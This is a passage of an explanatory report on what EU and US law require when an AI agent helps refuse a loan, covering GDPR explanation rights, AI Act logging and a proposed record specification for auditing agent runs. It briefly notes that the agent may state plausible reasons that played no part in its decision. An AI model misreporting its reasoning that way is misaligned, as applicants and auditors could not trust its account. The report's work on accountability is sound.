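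The case concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment found her financially unreliable. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, refused to explain it, partly on the grounds of trade secrecy. The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

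A suitable counterfactual for the loan applicant would be "If we had counted your freelance income, your debt payments would have come to 28% of your income, which is below our limit." The bank can establish this with arithmetic. It would have to rerun the agent to support a claim about the model's behaviour, such as "The agent would have counted the income if your file had not called it irregular."

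The more the employee relied on the agent, the stronger the applicant's claim to these rights under the GDPR. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 doesn't apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. But in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's recommendation.

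If the employee properly reviewed the application, Article 86 may still provide a right to an explanation, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so BEUC concludes that it doesn't apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski.

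### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, as it read in 2025, the lender had to state its principal reasons and couldn't just say that the applicant had failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

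"Debt payments too high in relation to income" is specific and was the ground for refusal, but the applicant might still not realize that the bank had ignored a fifth of her income. She would learn more from "irregular income", but that may not be why the agent left out the €600. It could have done so because of the note in her file, or it could have overlooked the payments. If the bank lets the agent write the reasons, it relies on the agent's account of what it considered, which may be inaccurate.

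### What authorities and auditors can ask for

Public authorities can ask for more than the applicant can. Mahale writes that the AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities access to technical documentation and to the data used to train and test a system. They can see source code only if the documentation and data are not enough. From December 2027, authorities can also demand the logs. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can get relevant documents through the market surveillance authority.

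The 2026 amendment gives wider powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems built on them. The Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" and to keep the relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors. But Cuatrecasas lists systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules among the exceptions, so the bank's agent would probably remain under national supervision.

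None of these provisions gives a private auditor a right of access. An auditor hired by the bank can see only what the bank agrees to provide, so the auditor would be wise to settle access in the contract before the bank deletes the logs.

If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, which can include a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, the provider must investigate. The provider is the company that developed the system or had it developed, and may be the bank itself. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Mahale considers this the closest the Act comes to requiring the provider to identify which part of an agent caused an outcome. The Act doesn't specify what records the investigation should use.

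### What the Act's records would show

Article 11 requires technical documentation, which must describe how a system's software components feed into each other. For the bank's agent, this might be a diagram showing that a document search passes its results to a model, which calls a calculator. The provider writes the documentation before the system goes on the market, so it can't show what happened to a particular application.

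Article 13 covers what providers must tell deployers, who need to understand a system's output before they can explain it to anyone else. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a standard card that accompanies an explanation of an individual output and states the explanation's limitations. Such a card could help the bank answer the applicant, but the bank would still need the facts of her case.

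Those facts would have to come from the logs. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and help deployers monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to *Article 12 record keeping*, those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

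There is no such list for credit decisions. Mahale looked for one in the Commission's request for a European logging standard, but the request only requires the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. A draft standard was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and may be more specific. As the law stands, the bank's logs might meet the three purposes even if they record only that the agent searched for documents, used a calculator and recommended refusal.

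The logs may not last long either. The provider has to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but companies have to keep logs for at least six months, and only those under their control. Banks keep logs as part of their existing financial records, which may have different retention periods.

### The record a causal explanation would need

Mahale's specification for agents sets out four levels of record and twelve requirements. The first level is what the Act already requires, and each later level adds to the one before it.

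| Level | What the record contains | Whether Article 12 clearly asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Required by the Act | Technical documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses | Yes, for the logs |
| 1. Steps can be reconstructed | The order and type of the steps, which output each one used, their inputs and outputs, and a fixed rule that determines the outcome | No |
| 2. Steps can be rerun | The source of each random choice, the model's probabilities, the exact software and hardware, which tools are safe to repeat, and outside data as the agent read it | No |
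| 3. Conclusions can be challenged | Logs kept as long as the documentation, a named holder for each part of the run, and the direction of each measured effect, with the number of cases in which a calculation was undefined | No |

At level 1, an auditor could see that the model read about the freelance income but left it out of the calculation. To find out whether the word "irregular" was the reason, the auditor would need to rerun the step with that word changed.

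Level 2 requires the original random draws because Mahale's preferred estimators reuse them, though that test doesn't strictly need them. With the saved context, the same model and enough reruns, the auditor could get a less precise answer without the draws. Many operators of commercial models may have to use this method, because they can't record draws that the provider doesn't release.

Some of the other requirements are easy to meet. Recording the order of steps and software versions mostly takes discipline, and making random choices reproducible is easy if developers plan for it but can't be done afterwards. Saving the model's probabilities is the most demanding requirement. Keeping everything for ten years would mean keeping the applicant's account statements that long, which may conflict with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data. Mahale acknowledges this but doesn't resolve it.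 No company has yet tried to meet the specification.

The specification doesn't require tamper-evident logs, though it lets companies store hashes of each step's inputs and outputs, as long as the originals remain available.

### Which explanations would be enough

| Duty | What could meet it in the loan case | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 of the AI Act | A summary of the agent's role, the employee's role and the main grounds for refusal | The summary leaves out the excluded income |
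| Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR | An account of the data and rules applied, with a counterfactual | The bank guesses how the model would have behaved |
| US reasons for refusal | The principal factors the bank actually considered | The agent supplies a plausible reason that played no part |
| Authorities' access to logs | The trace, perhaps with a dependency graph | The log contains too little detail |
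| Investigation of a serious incident | The trace, and reruns with one thing changed | The provider hasn't saved the context |

A summary can meet the first duty only if it is faithful to the record. For the second and third, the bank also needs evidence for any claim about what influenced the model. The agent's written reasoning could help the bank decide what to test, but it isn't enough by itself to show which factors the agent considered.

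None of these rules clearly requires an account of the model's internal process. Article 86 covers the system's role and the decision. The Court's judgment covers the data and principles applied, and rejects a complex formula as an explanation. American lenders don't have to say how a factor affected the result. Even the third level of Mahale's specification doesn't include the model's activations.

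An authority could still try to ask for one, because "explanations relating to" an AI system is a broad phrase and an investigation into causes might lead to the model itself. The Court's reference to the procedure "actually" applied could also be a problem for a bank whose model weighs the evidence in a way nobody can describe. But the authority would have to argue for that reading, and interpretability methods could rarely give a reliable answer for a commercial agent.

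*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's 2017 point that even an accurate explanation isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object to a decision. The loan applicant needs to know that the bank left out €600 a month of her income, so that she can send proof of it and ask for a new decision. A map of the model's features would be of little use to her. The bank could make its decision easier to contest by having the agent list every source of income and ordinary software apply a written rule about which ones count. If the rule excluded her freelance income, the bank could tell her exactly why, and she could dispute the rule.
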